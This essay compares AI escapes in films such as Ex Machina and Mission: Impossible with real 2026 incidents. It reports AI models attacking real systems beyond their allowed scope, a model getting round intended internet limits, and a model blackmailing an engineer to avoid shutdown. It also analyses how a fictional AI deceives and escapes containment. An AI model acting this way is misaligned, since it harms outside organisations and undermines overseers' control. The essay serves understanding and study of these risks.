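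In January 2015 the institute held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" as well as capable. Two months later, in the Slate article *Striking the Balance on Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Cecilia Tilli listed Hawking, Elon Musk and the astronomer Martin Rees among her fellow signatories. The institute's *2015 a year in review* reports a first round of research grants worth $7 million, funded by Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. Russell had proposed something close to this to GiveWell before the film came out, but with government funding.

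Musk appears briefly in *Transcendence* as himself, in the audience at one of Will's lectures, but the cameo is not evidence that the film persuaded him to fund research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014, is much more likely to have changed minds that year. Khatchadourian (2015) wrote in *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* article about Bostrom, that the book had "struck a nerve" and that Hawking and other physicists had echoed its warning. Hawking's article with Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek actually came out before the book, but Bostrom's ideas were already circulating, and Russell had discussed one of them with GiveWell in February.

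In 2016 Russell founded a research centre at Berkeley to work on AI that people can control. By then he was distancing himself from Hollywood. Russell (2019) told readers of the *New York Times* that he worried about a machine that pursued the objectives people had given it, with more information and foresight than they had. He said the problem was not the film industry's favourite plot, in which a humanoid robot becomes conscious and decides to hate people. Fortson reported that Russell also refused interviews unless the journalist agreed not to illustrate them with a Terminator.

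Fortson found that a little ironic, because in 2017 Russell and the institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt students and politicians. But the two positions are consistent, because *Slaughterbots* showed the weapons Russell was campaigning to ban. With *Transcendence*, he had to spend part of every interview explaining that nobody could upload a brain.

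On 25 July 2023, about three months before President Biden signed the 2023 order, Russell testified at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on how to regulate AI. Among other things, he asked for a mandatory kill switch, triggered if an AI system broke into other computers or copied itself. This resembles the plot of *Transcendence*, in which the only kill switch is a virus that also takes down the whole internet, but his testimony would probably have been much the same without the film. Computer worms had been copying themselves between machines since the 1980s, and Russell was already worried about controlling advanced AI before the film came out.

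## Ex Machina: an AI that gets out by winning over a person

The AI in Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* is a robot called Ava, who lives behind glass in a remote house. She gets out because a visitor changes how the locks work. Scientists and philosophers have admired the film since it opened, but evidence that it influenced government is hard to find.

### How Ava gets out

Caleb Smith, a programmer at the search-engine company Blue Book, wins a week with its founder, Nathan Bateman, and is flown by helicopter to Nathan's house. Nathan makes him sign a non-disclosure agreement, so he can't ask anyone outside for advice. Key cards control the doors, and Nathan's opens all of them. The only other resident is Kyoko. Nathan passes her off as a human companion who speaks no English, but she turns out to be a robot too. The project's security therefore depends on Nathan, who drinks heavily, keeping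 hold of his card.

Nathan says he wants a Turing test, in which a judge talks to an unseen partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. Caleb objects that he can see Ava is a machine. Nathan replies that she would pass the ordinary test, and he wants to know whether Caleb still feels she is conscious after seeing that she is a machine.

The Turing test that Caleb is asked to run is a cover story. Nathan is really testing whether Ava can use Caleb to escape, and he picked Caleb for an emotional profile that made him likely to help her. The experiment measures Ava's abilities fairly well, since she needs to understand and persuade another mind, but it is a terrible safety arrangement because it succeeds when containment fails.

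Ava has found that she can overload the house's electricity supply through the plates that charge her batteries. Each power cut turns off Nathan's cameras, and during one she warns Caleb that Nathan is a liar. But the power cuts don't free her, because the doors lock when the electricity fails.

Ava tells Caleb she would like to see the outside world, and lets him believe she is attracted to him. He then learns that Nathan plans to upgrade her after the test, wiping her memory, and finds footage of earlier robots Nathan also held captive. Caleb's job was to work out what was going on in Ava's mind. In a question-and-answer session published in *“Ex Machina” Reimagines Artificial Intelligence* (Grbic, 2015), Garland said that at a certain point Caleb stops thinking about this "and he gets it wrong".

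Caleb tells Ava that he will get Nathan drunk, take his card and reprogram the security system so that the doors open in a power cut. Nathan hears the plan through a battery-powered camera and is so pleased with it that he explains the whole experiment to Caleb. He thinks he has caught the plot in time. But Caleb had suspected that Nathan was watching and had already changed the system, so when Ava cuts the power, the doors open and she walks out of her room.

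Nathan knocks Caleb unconscious and tries to stop Ava. He overpowers her and breaks off her left forearm, but Kyoko stabs him in the back, and Ava takes the knife and kills him. Ava repairs herself with parts and artificial skin from the earlier robots, so that she looks fully human. She leaves with Nathan's card, ignoring Caleb, who is locked in and pleading with her. The helicopter that was due to collect Caleb takes her instead, apparently without the pilot checking who she is.

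Caleb could probably have let Ava out with the stolen card even without the power cuts, which on their own would only have locked her in more firmly. The decisive failures are Nathan's choice of tester, Caleb's trust in Ava and Nathan's confidence that he was outwitting them both. A better lock would not have fixed any of these, but requiring two people to approve any change to the security system might have, as might keeping the person who talks to the AI away from the controls.

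Nathan meant to confine Ava, so her leaving is an escape in the full sense, and she is also a rogue AI once he is dead. She has one body, makes no copies of herself and uses no computer network to get away, although Nathan used data from his search company to build her mind.

### Deceiver or prisoner

Many viewers take Ava for a villain. Fortune's *The best A.I. movies and TV shows* (2020) describes the hero as "outsmarted by a sociopathic female robot", though the writer admitted to not having seen the film and was passing on colleagues' suggestions. The technology writer Azeem Azhar argued more carefully that the story is pessimistic and in line with Nick Bostrom's warnings about how hard it would be to control an AI that can plan, or to know what it would do once free. On this reading, Ava's interest in Caleb is only a means of escape, and she drops it once she can leave.

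Garland disagrees. Scene Creek's *Alex Garland Talks Allegiances and A.I. in Ex Machina* quotes him as saying "All I can say is I'm with Ava". In the session that Grbic published, he called her the secret protagonist, shut in a prison with a jailer and the jailer's friend. She tricks the two men, but he thought her actions "quite legitimate" for someone who wants to get out. He also compared making an AI to having a child, who a parent would hope outlives them. NPR's *More Fear Of Human Intelligence Than Artificial Intelligence In 'Ex Machina'* (2015) reports him saying that the film's anxiety is directed much more at the humans.

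Ava's killing of Nathan fits Garland's reading well enough, since he was about to erase her. Why she leaves Caleb locked in is harder to explain, because he had risked a great deal to free her and she could have let him out on her way. She may have feared that he would tell people what she was, but the film doesn't make this clear. The opposite reading has a weakness too, since Nathan was testing whether she could deceive someone and left her no other way to escape.

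The two readings support opposite rules. If Ava is a dangerous machine, the house needed better security, but if she is a person, Nathan had no right to keep her there, and better security would have made the wrong worse. Garland took the second view in an interview for Scientific American's *The Inner Lives of Robots*. When the interviewer suggested that the film shows people would be unable to control AIs, he answered that they shouldn't try to, because a sentient AI would have rights. He had in mind the open letter from the Puerto Rico conference, which he understood as scientists promising that AIs would do what people wanted. He could accept that only if the AIs were not self-aware.

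Garland called it a statement of fact that AI is potentially dangerous, and the film compares AI to the atomic bomb, but he was more immediately worried about technology companies. He told Scientific American that he suspected the run of AI films had less to do with AI than with surveillance. One person involved in financing *Ex Machina* accepted the walking, talking robot but doubted that audiences would believe a mobile phone could gather so much data about its owner. Edward Snowden's revelations about government surveillance came out after production had begun. If Garland's own account of the film had inspired a law, it might well have dealt with privacy.

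### The scientific advisers

Garland regretted not having the science of an earlier film, *Sunshine*, properly checked, so for *Ex Machina* he looked for experts who would challenge him. His consultants included Adam Rutherford, a geneticist and broadcaster, and Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London whose book *Embodiment and the Inner Life* (2010) had helped Garland arrive at the idea for the film.

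Shanahan plays down his part in the film. In Y Combinator's podcast interview *Ex Machina's Scientific Advisor* (2017), he recalled that Garland emailed him unexpectedly, that the script was about 95 per cent finished when he read it, and that he corrected a few small phrases. He had told Colin Smith much the same in an interview for Imperial around the film's release, and thought his main influence had come through the book.

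That influence may include how Ava gets out. Shanahan's book draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that people treat each other as conscious by responding to behaviour, without first weighing up evidence. Caleb is there to assess Ava, but after a few conversations he treats her as a fellow creature and then opens the door. Shanahan said he would like to think that this came partly from his book.

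The advisers also influenced the film's discussion of the Turing test. Garland recalled that one of his expert readers told him the test needs blind controls, which led him to write the speech about what comes after the Turing test. Shanahan admired Nathan's line about showing Caleb the robot so much that he named the procedure "the Garland test". Shanahan took no credit for the line, so the correction may have come from someone else.

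Shanahan told Garland that Ava's smile as she leaves the house at the end of the film was too human, but Garland kept it. Shanahan guessed that Garland leaned towards thinking she was conscious in the way people are, since nobody else is there to see the smile. The published script contains a direction that is not in the finished film, showing the helicopter pilot through Ava's senses, with waveforms and facial-recognition data, as something utterly alien. Had the film included it, more viewers might have thought of her as a machine.

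The one thing Shanahan got on screen was some code he wrote at home over a bottle of sake. It appears in a window on Caleb's monitor when Caleb reprograms the locks. Running it prints the ISBN of Shanahan's book. Viewers found the code almost at once and complained about his programming style.

The film impressed the experts less as a forecast than as philosophy. Shanahan liked Garland's decision to set it "10 minutes into the future", with a real Norwegian hotel as the house and only a few futuristic objects, such as Ava's gel brain. He thought it was fair to invent the brain, because nobody knew how to build a mind like hers. But he told Y Combinator that a robot body and a human-like character are there mainly because they make a good story, and that advanced AI need not have either. LAist's *Cognitive robotics mastermind inspired 'Ex Machina' film* also reports that he emphasized how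 theoretical any such discussion was. Garland thought that sentient machines were "not even in the ballpark".

Viewers often asked why Nathan hadn't given Ava the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human. Shanahan replied that Asimov wrote the laws to produce stories about how they go wrong. He added that in 2017 no AI could understand them, so any such rule would have to bind the engineers. That point applies well to Nathan, who answers to nobody. Today's chatbots can explain the laws, but that doesn't guarantee that they would obey them.

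### Who has named the film in government

Some British and American officials have used *Ex Machina* as an illustration, but none appears to have said that it changed their mind about AI.

On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, opened a short Lords debate on keeping advanced AI safe and controllable. He warned that superintelligent machines would not let people pull the plug, and recommended "a wonderful film about all this called 'Ex Machina'", in which he said the AI does not allow this (Parallel Parliament, 2026). His summary is loose, because nobody in the film tries to unplug Ava, and she causes the power cuts herself. But Nathan does plan to wipe her memory, and she kills him before he can.

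Fairfax went on to ask the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban. He had several reasons besides the film. The motion quoted a recent warning from the head of MI5 about autonomous systems that may evade human control, and ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban, had helped to prepare the speech. Fairfax traced his interest to a book, *The Silicon Idol*, and said he had first spoken on the subject as a peer in his twenties, decades before the film was released. He recommended the film in support of a ban on building machines like the one it depicts, although its director sides with the machine.

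None of the next seven speakers discussed the film. Lord Goldsmith instead cited a real experiment in which one of Anthropic's models tried to blackmail an engineer after learning it would be shut down. Baroness Kidron said AI would evade control because "we have designed systems in which no one is responsible", and in which nobody can see clearly or intervene in time. Her description also fits Nathan's house well, though she did not intend the comparison.

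The other example is *AI, Finance, Movies, and the Law*, a 2024 speech at Yale Law School by Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. According to PostTrade 360's *Rom-com guy Gensler shares his references on AI's promise and threat*, his deputy had suggested that he start with *Ex Machina*. But it was the day before Valentine's Day, and Gensler, who called himself "a bit of a rom-com guy", started with *Her* and mentioned *Ex Machina* later. If he could choose his opening film by taste and the date, his views on financial regulation probably didn't come from either film.

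A third apparent mention comes from a blog post about a parliamentary report on robotics and AI. *Who's afraid of the big bad robot?* (Cameron, 2016) gave the impression that the report named both *Star Wars* and *Ex Machina* as fiction that technology had yet to match. The committee's interim chair did make that comparison, but her example in the statement carried by Wired-Gov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016) was *Star Wars*. Cameron probably added *Ex Machina*.

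*Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), a report by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, has a better-documented link to *Transcendence* than to *Ex Machina*. Its introduction quotes the article that Hawking and his three co-authors had tied to *Transcendence*, so members of parliament did notice the article two years later. But the report quotes it only once, to support the point that experts disagreed about whether human-like AI was possible. The committee recommended a standing commission on AI and thought it too soon for sector-wide regulations.

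*Ex Machina* has a much stronger record among researchers. The neuroscientist Anil Seth praised its intellectual seriousness in *New Scientist*, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought it was the best exploration yet of whether a computer could have the morally relevant powers of a person. The University of Chicago's *Scientists discuss* describes a panel on the science of AI that used a screening of the film as its starting point. Shanahan, who joined Google DeepMind in 2017, still lists the film in his biography at Imperial College London. He told Smith that the publicity had given him a great chance to discuss his field with the public. These examples suggest the film helps experts explain ideas they already had.

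Politicians tend to cite older or bigger films. In NPR's *Lawmakers* (2017), the two chairmen of a new AI group in the US Congress mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the *Terminator* films, more than two years after *Ex Machina* opened in America. Lord Suri cited *The Terminator* and the *Avengers* films in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018). *The Terminator* was again the example when peers discussed Hollywood and fear of AI in March 2024, according to Lynch's *Hollywood has ‘helped to fan flames of fear about AI’, peers hear* (2024). The most likely reason is that speakers want a film everyone in the room knows. Before Fairfax recommended *Ex Machina*, he said he did not know whether any of the other peers had seen it.

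## Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning: the Entity and its spread through the world's networks

*Dead Reckoning* reached a far larger audience than *Ex Machina*. Its AI, the Entity, is much harder to picture because it has no body and almost never speaks. Looper's *Who Is 'The Entity'?* observes that the film treats it more like a demon or an evil god than a machine. The Entity's opponent is Ethan Hunt (Tom Cruise), who works for a secret American agency and spends most of the film chasing a key.

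### From sabotage tool to rogue AI

Chronologically, the story starts when the United States gets an AI cyberweapon aboard the *Sevastopol*, a new Russian stealth submarine on its first mission, to test whether the program can sabotage the systems that keep the submarine hidden. The program goes well beyond this, feeding the crew false sonar readings of an enemy. The crew fires a torpedo, which comes back and hits the submarine, sinking it in the Bering Sea with everyone aboard.

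The program, now called the Entity, disappears into the world's computer networks. It has broken into banks and intelligence agencies by the time Hunt hears of it. The head of the CIA warns that it could control the world's defence and financial networks. For a while it seems to do nothing with its access.

Viewers see the sinking in the opening minutes but learn about the American sabotage only near the end, when Denlinger, the Director of National Intelligence, explains it on a train. Until then, it looks as if a Russian defence system has attacked its own crew, so some news reports wrongly call the Entity Russian-made. This error turns a story about Americans losing control of a weapon they released on purpose into a warning about a rival's carelessness.

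The film is vague about how the program got from a submerged submarine to the internet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk, took the program on the submarine to be an early version, and complained in *Mission Impossible: Dead Reckoning Part 1 AI Takeaways* (2023) that its makers ignored the disaster and kept developing it until it escaped. In other summaries, the program on the submarine escapes by itself. In both accounts, an old copy remains in the wreck, and the rest of the plot depends on it.

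The Entity is a rogue AI that has escaped, although its makers deliberately put it on someone else's submarine. It also seems to replicate itself. Mind Matters' *Mission Impossible: Don't Bother Me With Facts* (2023) describes it writing increasingly sophisticated code to hide in the cloud and distribute itself across the web.

### How it gets its way

The Entity's main weapon is false information, and it falsifies video and records as well as sonar. According to Quartz, it can scrub live video feeds, imitate voices and crack identity checks, including fingerprint checks. Flicks' *Dead Reckoning Part One has a truly great modern villain* adds that it can delete whole histories or write its own. American intelligence staff respond by typing out their digital files on paper. Hunt's team also goes back to older tools, which The Conversation says include physical archives and analogue communications.

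The best demonstration comes in Venice, where the Entity imitates the voice of Hunt's colleague Benji over the radio. As Hunt runs through the alleys at night, it directs him into a narrow passage where an assassin called Paris is waiting, while the real Benji shouts that he isn't the one talking. The Entity doesn't have to persuade Hunt, because he already trusts Benji's voice.

The Entity also predicts what people will do and gives its forecasts to Gabriel, its chief human agent. After Hunt spares Paris's life in Venice, the Entity calculates that she will betray Gabriel, so Gabriel stabs her. She then saves Hunt and tells him that the key is connected to the *Sevastopol*. The prediction comes true, but partly because Gabriel acted on it, and Hunt learns the Entity's most important secret as a result.

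The Entity needs people like Gabriel because the key is a physical object, which a program can't steal by itself. Human agents also let it reach computers with no network connection. Mowshowitz pointed out that disconnecting a system doesn't protect it if the AI can blackmail the people who look after it.

He also thought the Entity was too powerful for the plot. It can speak into Gabriel's ear at any moment, and Hunt is the only serious threat to it, yet Gabriel keeps failing to kill him. It plants a bomb, apparently just to send the heroes a message, and they disarm it with a second to spare. An AI that really foresaw everything would have won at the start, so the writers have to let it make mistakes without explaining them.

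### The key, and why governments want it

The Entity's one known weakness is its source code, which is held in a chamber in the wreck. A cross-shaped key in two interlocking parts opens the chamber, and whoever gets there can supposedly control or destroy the Entity. Only Denlinger knows where the chamber is, and everyone else is chasing the key without knowing what it opens.

Every government in the film wants the Entity for itself. In a line that Flicks quotes, whoever controls it "controls the concept of truth", and a country with that power could read its rivals' secrets and invent evidence against them. The governments are driven as much by fear of each other as by ambition. If one promised to use the key only to destroy the Entity, the others would have no way to check, and a government that gave up the race might let a less scrupulous one gain control of the Entity.

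Even the Americans are divided. The head of the CIA is secretly the buyer of the completed key. Without telling the others, Denlinger proposes an alliance with the Entity and tells Gabriel that only he, Denlinger, knows where the code is. Gabriel kills him to keep the location secret.

Only Hunt's team wants to destroy the Entity, as the Taipei Times (2023) also noted. The team is free to do so because it isn't trying to protect any one country's position. But Hunt usually argues that nobody should have so much power. Mowshowitz noticed that Hunt rarely makes the more worrying argument, that trying to control the Entity would fail and get everyone killed.

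Mowshowitz nevertheless thought that the governments were the most realistic part of the film. He found it far more likely that states would keep competing to use a hostile AI than that humanity would unite against it, as people often assume. He was surprised that no character suggests shutting down the internet or having countries work together to kill the Entity. He conceded that this was "sort of" fictional evidence. The film shows what two screenwriters found believable and what audiences accepted, but it can't establish how a real government would behave.

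### Where the idea came from

The idea for the film predates ChatGPT, which was released less than eight months before the film reached cinemas. McQuarrie traced the idea to talks with Cruise in 2018 or 2019, when they were looking for a new threat after nuclear, chemical and biological ones. /Film's *Christopher McQuarrie Likens Mission* reports that he told Collider the conversation was about information technology and "what, now, everyone is talking about is AI".

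Nicholas Hoult, the first actor cast as the villain, left the production in 2020 because of scheduling conflicts during the pandemic, and Esai Morales replaced him. McQuarrie and his colleagues then reworked the story and came up with the Entity. Filming began in September 2020 and the main shoot ended in September 2021, fourteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The first trailer was online by May 2022. The pandemic delayed the film's release by two years from its original date of July 2021, when most people had not yet used a chatbot.

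Gizmodo reports that Cruise and McQuarrie were at first hesitant to make technology the villain, and that McQuarrie recalled telling Cruise the idea "would have been too intellectual for most people" two or three years earlier. One cast member remembered thinking of it as "a really good sort of science fiction-y idea", according to Looper's report from the New York premiere. By the time of the premiere, Hollywood's writers were on strike, partly over studios' use of AI, and its actors were about to join them.

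McQuarrie presented the film as reassurance rather than a warning. He told Collider that he had sensed a general anxiety about technology and wanted to give audiences a release from it. He compared the film to *Top Gun*, which reassured audiences worried about the Cold War in 1986 that "everything was ultimately gonna be okay". Any viewers who left *Dead Reckoning* more frightened of AI had the opposite reaction to the one he intended, though the film can't have reassured them much by ending halfway through the story with the Entity still at large.

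The filmmakers also had trouble with an invisible villain. At a late test screening, the director Edgar Wright asked why there was no sound to signal the Entity's presence, so McQuarrie and Cruise created one.

### The Final Reckoning

*Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning*, released in May 2025, picks up two months later. Hunt has the key, and the Entity is taking over the world's nuclear arsenals one country at a time. It has help from a doomsday cult whose members have infiltrated governments and armed forces. One member, a diver on an American submarine, tries to kill Hunt. The Entity shows Hunt a vision of nuclear war and demands access to a digital bunker in South Africa, where it could survive such a war.

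To stop the Entity, Hunt dives to the *Sevastopol* and recovers the Podkova, a module that holds the Entity's source code. His colleague Luther has written malware called the Poison Pill. Hunt has to connect the two while the rest of the team waits in the bunker. The plan is to trick the Entity into moving into a small removable drive when it tries to enter the bunker's main computer.

Meanwhile, American leaders discuss a nuclear first strike, but President Sloane refuses to order one. The Entity gains control of every arsenal. After a chase between biplanes, Hunt joins the two devices in mid-air, and his colleague Grace pulls out the drive just before the missiles launch.

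The Entity therefore survives, as Gizmodo's article on the sequel notes. Grace gives the drive to Hunt, who leaves with it although he has insisted through two films that nobody should have such power. The head of the CIA gets only the burnt-out module.

Mowshowitz had complained that nobody in the first film considered life without the internet. The sequel takes up that possibility. According to the British Film Institute's article on the film, the choice is between losing the internet and a nuclear apocalypse, and Hunt and Gabriel fight in old biplanes because those aren't connected to anything.

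The filmmakers seem to have settled much of the Entity's history late. In the sequel it descends from the Rabbit's Foot, a mysterious object that Hunt stole in the third film (2006). But when McQuarrie listed the series' earlier threats for Collider in 2023, he said of the Rabbit's Foot, "God knows what threat that was". He told TheWrap that early cuts of the sequel failed because characters kept discussing the Entity before viewers knew what it was. He fixed this with a new opening, in which a voice explains what the Entity is and what it wants. According to ScreenCrush, Hunt's confrontation with the Entity was shot two days before the edit was final. These late changes complicate any reading of the films as a carefully worked-out model of a rogue AI.

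### Whether the source code would help

Both films depend on the idea that an old copy of the Entity's code gives someone power over the Entity now. Ordinary software doesn't work this way. A person who finds an early copy of a word processor can't use it to delete a stranger's letters without a way into the stranger's computer, such as a secret password that the makers built into every copy or a flaw that all the copies share.

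Source code is even less informative for modern AI. Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told The Washington Post that the code "wouldn't tell you what you need to know", as quoted in Looper's *Mission: Impossible 7 Terrified President Biden*. She said this was because reproducing an AI's decisions would also take the model's weights and knowledge of what data it had access to. The code mostly describes how to do the arithmetic, while the weights contain what the system has learned.

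The copy of the Entity's code in the wreck is also out of date. Mowshowitz called the plan to use it "obvious nonsense", because the Entity has been learning and rewriting itself since the copy was made. He hoped that in the sequel somebody would try the old code, it would fail, and everyone would die.

Some of his readers were less sure, and their comments under his post contain the best defence of the plot. One asked him to imagine an AI that collects paperclips but shuts down if somebody emails it a photo of an octopus juggling. If it writes an improved version of itself, it will hand over control only to a successor with the same goals and the same exception. Someone who read the original code could therefore shut down any later version by sending the photo. This commenter had not seen the film and thought the Entity's purpose was something like Russian naval supremacy.

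Another reader replied that an AI need not value everything it does. Its behavior, its beliefs about itself and its view of what it ought to do may all differ, and a later version will depend heavily on what the AI has learned in the meantime. That version might keep collecting paperclips but drop the octopus. A third answer was that designers could in principle prove mathematically which features would survive a rewrite, and that a film deserves the benefit of the doubt.

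The second reader seems to be right, at least about the Entity. A system with almost any goal will achieve less of it when switched off, so it has a reason to remove its off switch whenever it rewrites itself. To prevent this, its makers would have to give it the goal of keeping the switch and ensure that every later version keeps that goal. Nobody has a reliable way to do that, and the Entity's makers couldn't limit it to disabling a submarine's stealth systems.

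An old copy could still be useful. Luther might study the Podkova to find the Entity's weaknesses, as antivirus companies do with captured viruses. But he would then have to get his attack to every computer running the Entity before any copy detected and repaired the flaw. If he missed one copy, it could spread again.

The sequel avoids this difficulty by having the Entity come to Ethan. It needs the bunker to survive a nuclear war, which is a fairly good reason for it to gather in one place. But software usually moves by being copied, so the original stays in place unless something deletes it. Grace's drive would hold only one copy of the Entity, and the other copies would still control the missiles.

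Governments would have a more believable reason to want the wreck if the chamber held the weights as well as the code, because whoever opened it could then build a second Entity. That would give them no power over the first, but it would explain the race for the key and give Hunt an even better reason to destroy whatever was down there.

### What experts made of the rest

Hanna called the Entity as a whole "absurd". No AI of the time could hack into almost any electronic system by itself, and she thought it impossible to predict people's actions down to the second.

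Sasha Luccioni, then a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, judged the Venice scene in a video about AI in films. She called the voice cloning "spot-on" and said it was already possible. Late in 2023, people had asked her to check a recording of London's mayor that was very hard to tell from the real thing. But she gave the scene only a three, compared with an eight for a *Terminator 2* clip. She objected that AI is a tool and won't wake up by itself and start hacking satellites. She also laughed when Hunt's colleagues smashed their equipment, because most AI models don't run on people's own devices. That seems a little harsh, since destroying a computer does at least remove an intruder from it.

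The Mind Matters columnist claimed more broadly that AI would never be sentient and would never write code beyond what its programmers intended or could explain.

These comments date from 2023 and 2024, and the ones about hacking are now outdated. *OpenAI: Our models accidentally compromised Hugging Face* (Nusca, July 2026) reported on a break-in at Hugging Face, where Luccioni worked when she made the video. A PBS article from the same year describes AI agents that were trained to be persistent and sometimes given impossible tasks. These agents looked for ways to cheat and gained access to systems they had no permission to use.

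Hardly anything the Entity does in the plot depends on its being sentient, though the film's characters call it that. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told PBS that agents go rogue for several reasons other than sentience, including training that teaches them to follow users' instructions. Stuart Russell compared such agents to a program that beats a person at chess, which is also just pursuing its objective.

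Military.com's *Are We Building 'The Entity'?* (2026) found that humans still control military AI, though its rapid expansion is raising questions about oversight. Hanna's other objection, about prediction, has held up better than the one about hacking. An AI agent that can break into a company's servers is still far from predicting, a day ahead, who will be standing on which bridge in Venice.

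## What the four escapes share and how they compare with real AI systems

The table sets the four escapes side by side.

| | *Her* | *Transcendence* | *Ex Machina* | *Dead Reckoning* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI is | Samantha, a commercial operating system | A dying scientist's uploaded mind | Ava, a humanoid robot | The Entity, an American cyberweapon |
| What held it | Only the hardware it ran on | A computer with no internet connection | A locked room in a remote house | An assignment to sabotage one submarine |
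| How it got out | It helped to write an upgrade, and later left | Evelyn put it online | Caleb changed how the locks worked | The film is vague |
| Whether it copied itself | Unknown | Very nearly, through networked computers | No | Apparently, across the internet |
| What resources it used | Ordinary computers, then something unexplained | Stock-market profits, a computing centre, tiny particles | One body, spare parts and the house's electricity | Hacked networks, banks and agencies |
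| Which people helped | None | Evelyn | Caleb | Gabriel and his hired killers |
| What could stop it | Nobody tries | A virus, if the upload accepts it | Locks, or wiping her memory | Supposedly, its original source code |

Only *Transcendence* and *Dead Reckoning* show an AI spreading through computer networks while people try to stop it, and in *Transcendence* it isn't clear that the AI means any harm. In *Her*, nobody fears Samantha, and in *Ex Machina*, Ava escapes on foot. Half of this small set is therefore of little use to anyone worried about self-replication.

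All four films treat the AI as a single character with a stable personality. Samantha grows, but she is recognisably Samantha in all 8,316 of her conversations. The characters in *Transcendence* argue about whether the upload is really Will, but they assume the answer is the same on every computer the upload reaches. The Entity has the same aims wherever it is. A screenplay more or less requires this, since an audience could hardly follow thousands of slightly different copies.

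### Security tests that reached real systems

The best-documented real cases came from routine security testing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, disclosed that some of the company's Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which involves breaking into a practice machine to retrieve hidden information. Each model was told that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests had left the connection open.

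In August the company found a fourth case, and on 9 September it published a much longer assessment. By then the cases involved four models and seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model broke into outside accounts, then stopped after identifying them as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into real systems after being unable to abort its task.

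These count as escapes, but no model copied itself anywhere, and none was rogue.

Anthropic changed its mind about what caused the incidents. In July it thought they were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which had been told that the targets were simulated and seemed to believe it. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It now described two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate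 separately.

*Dead Reckoning* comes closest to this. The Entity also starts out in a test of its hacking skills and goes far beyond what its makers wanted. But the Americans put it aboard the submarine on purpose, whereas Anthropic and its partner left an internet connection open without knowing it. None of the four films has an escape caused by a setting that nobody checked. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

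The films are less accurate about motive. Ava wants her freedom, the upload wants to repair the world for his wife, and the Entity seems to want power. Anthropic found no sign that its models had any goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done. The harm came from models trying too hard to pass a test. Film AIs also tend to understand their situation better than the people around them. The Claude models misjudged theirs, or at least reasoned as if they had, and most of them kept treating real companies as part of the exercise.

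No one noticed the real cases at the time, whereas an escape in a film usually comes with something obvious, such as a power cut or a torpedo. The earliest case dates from January 2026, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected anything. The company found the first three cases by searching 141,006 test runs. It later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

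Anthropic had begun looking because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. That incident is closer to a film escape, since the models broke out of an isolated test environment instead of finding a connection already open.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a different kind of incident in the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran one security challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real people and organisations without permission. The agents didn't need to escape to do this, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it.

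On 20 September an OpenAI research model in training gained limited internet access, although the company had meant it to search only a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026) reports that the model reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The pause, which OpenAI counts from 20 September, ended on 1 October.

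Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, described the pause as the company's second in three months. Just before announcing it, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. In one case, they found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. The company said it expected to pause again as new problems emerged. In November, OpenAI concluded more broadly from the Hugging Face break-in that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. OpenAI now monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools.

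No developer in the four films manages even an eleven-day pause. Elements never appears in the last part of *Her*, Evelyn sends away the colleague who wants to switch off the upload, and Nathan stops to explain his experiment after he discovers the escape plan.

### One character or many runs

AISI's figures fit badly with the idea of an AI as a single person. The same challenge produced harmful behaviour in about one run in twelve, so a tester who ran it once would probably have seen none and might have concluded that the models were safe.

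Anthropic's re-runs support the same conclusion. When the company restarted the research model from earlier points in its incident, it usually carried on attacking, so the original decision to stop on its own, which makes it look like the best behaved of the four, may have been luck. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that were shown individual pieces of evidence from its incident, without the preceding context, were much more likely than the original to recognise that the system was real. Mythos 5 was also more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

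Viewers of *Ex Machina* can argue about whether Ava is cruel or merely desperate because she leaves Caleb behind only once. If Nathan could have restarted her a hundred times from the moment her door opened, she might have let Caleb out in some of those runs. For a real model, the useful questions are how often it does something and under what conditions. In one of Anthropic's simulated tests, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Those rates are some help to a regulator, although Anthropic is unsure how far they apply to real systems.

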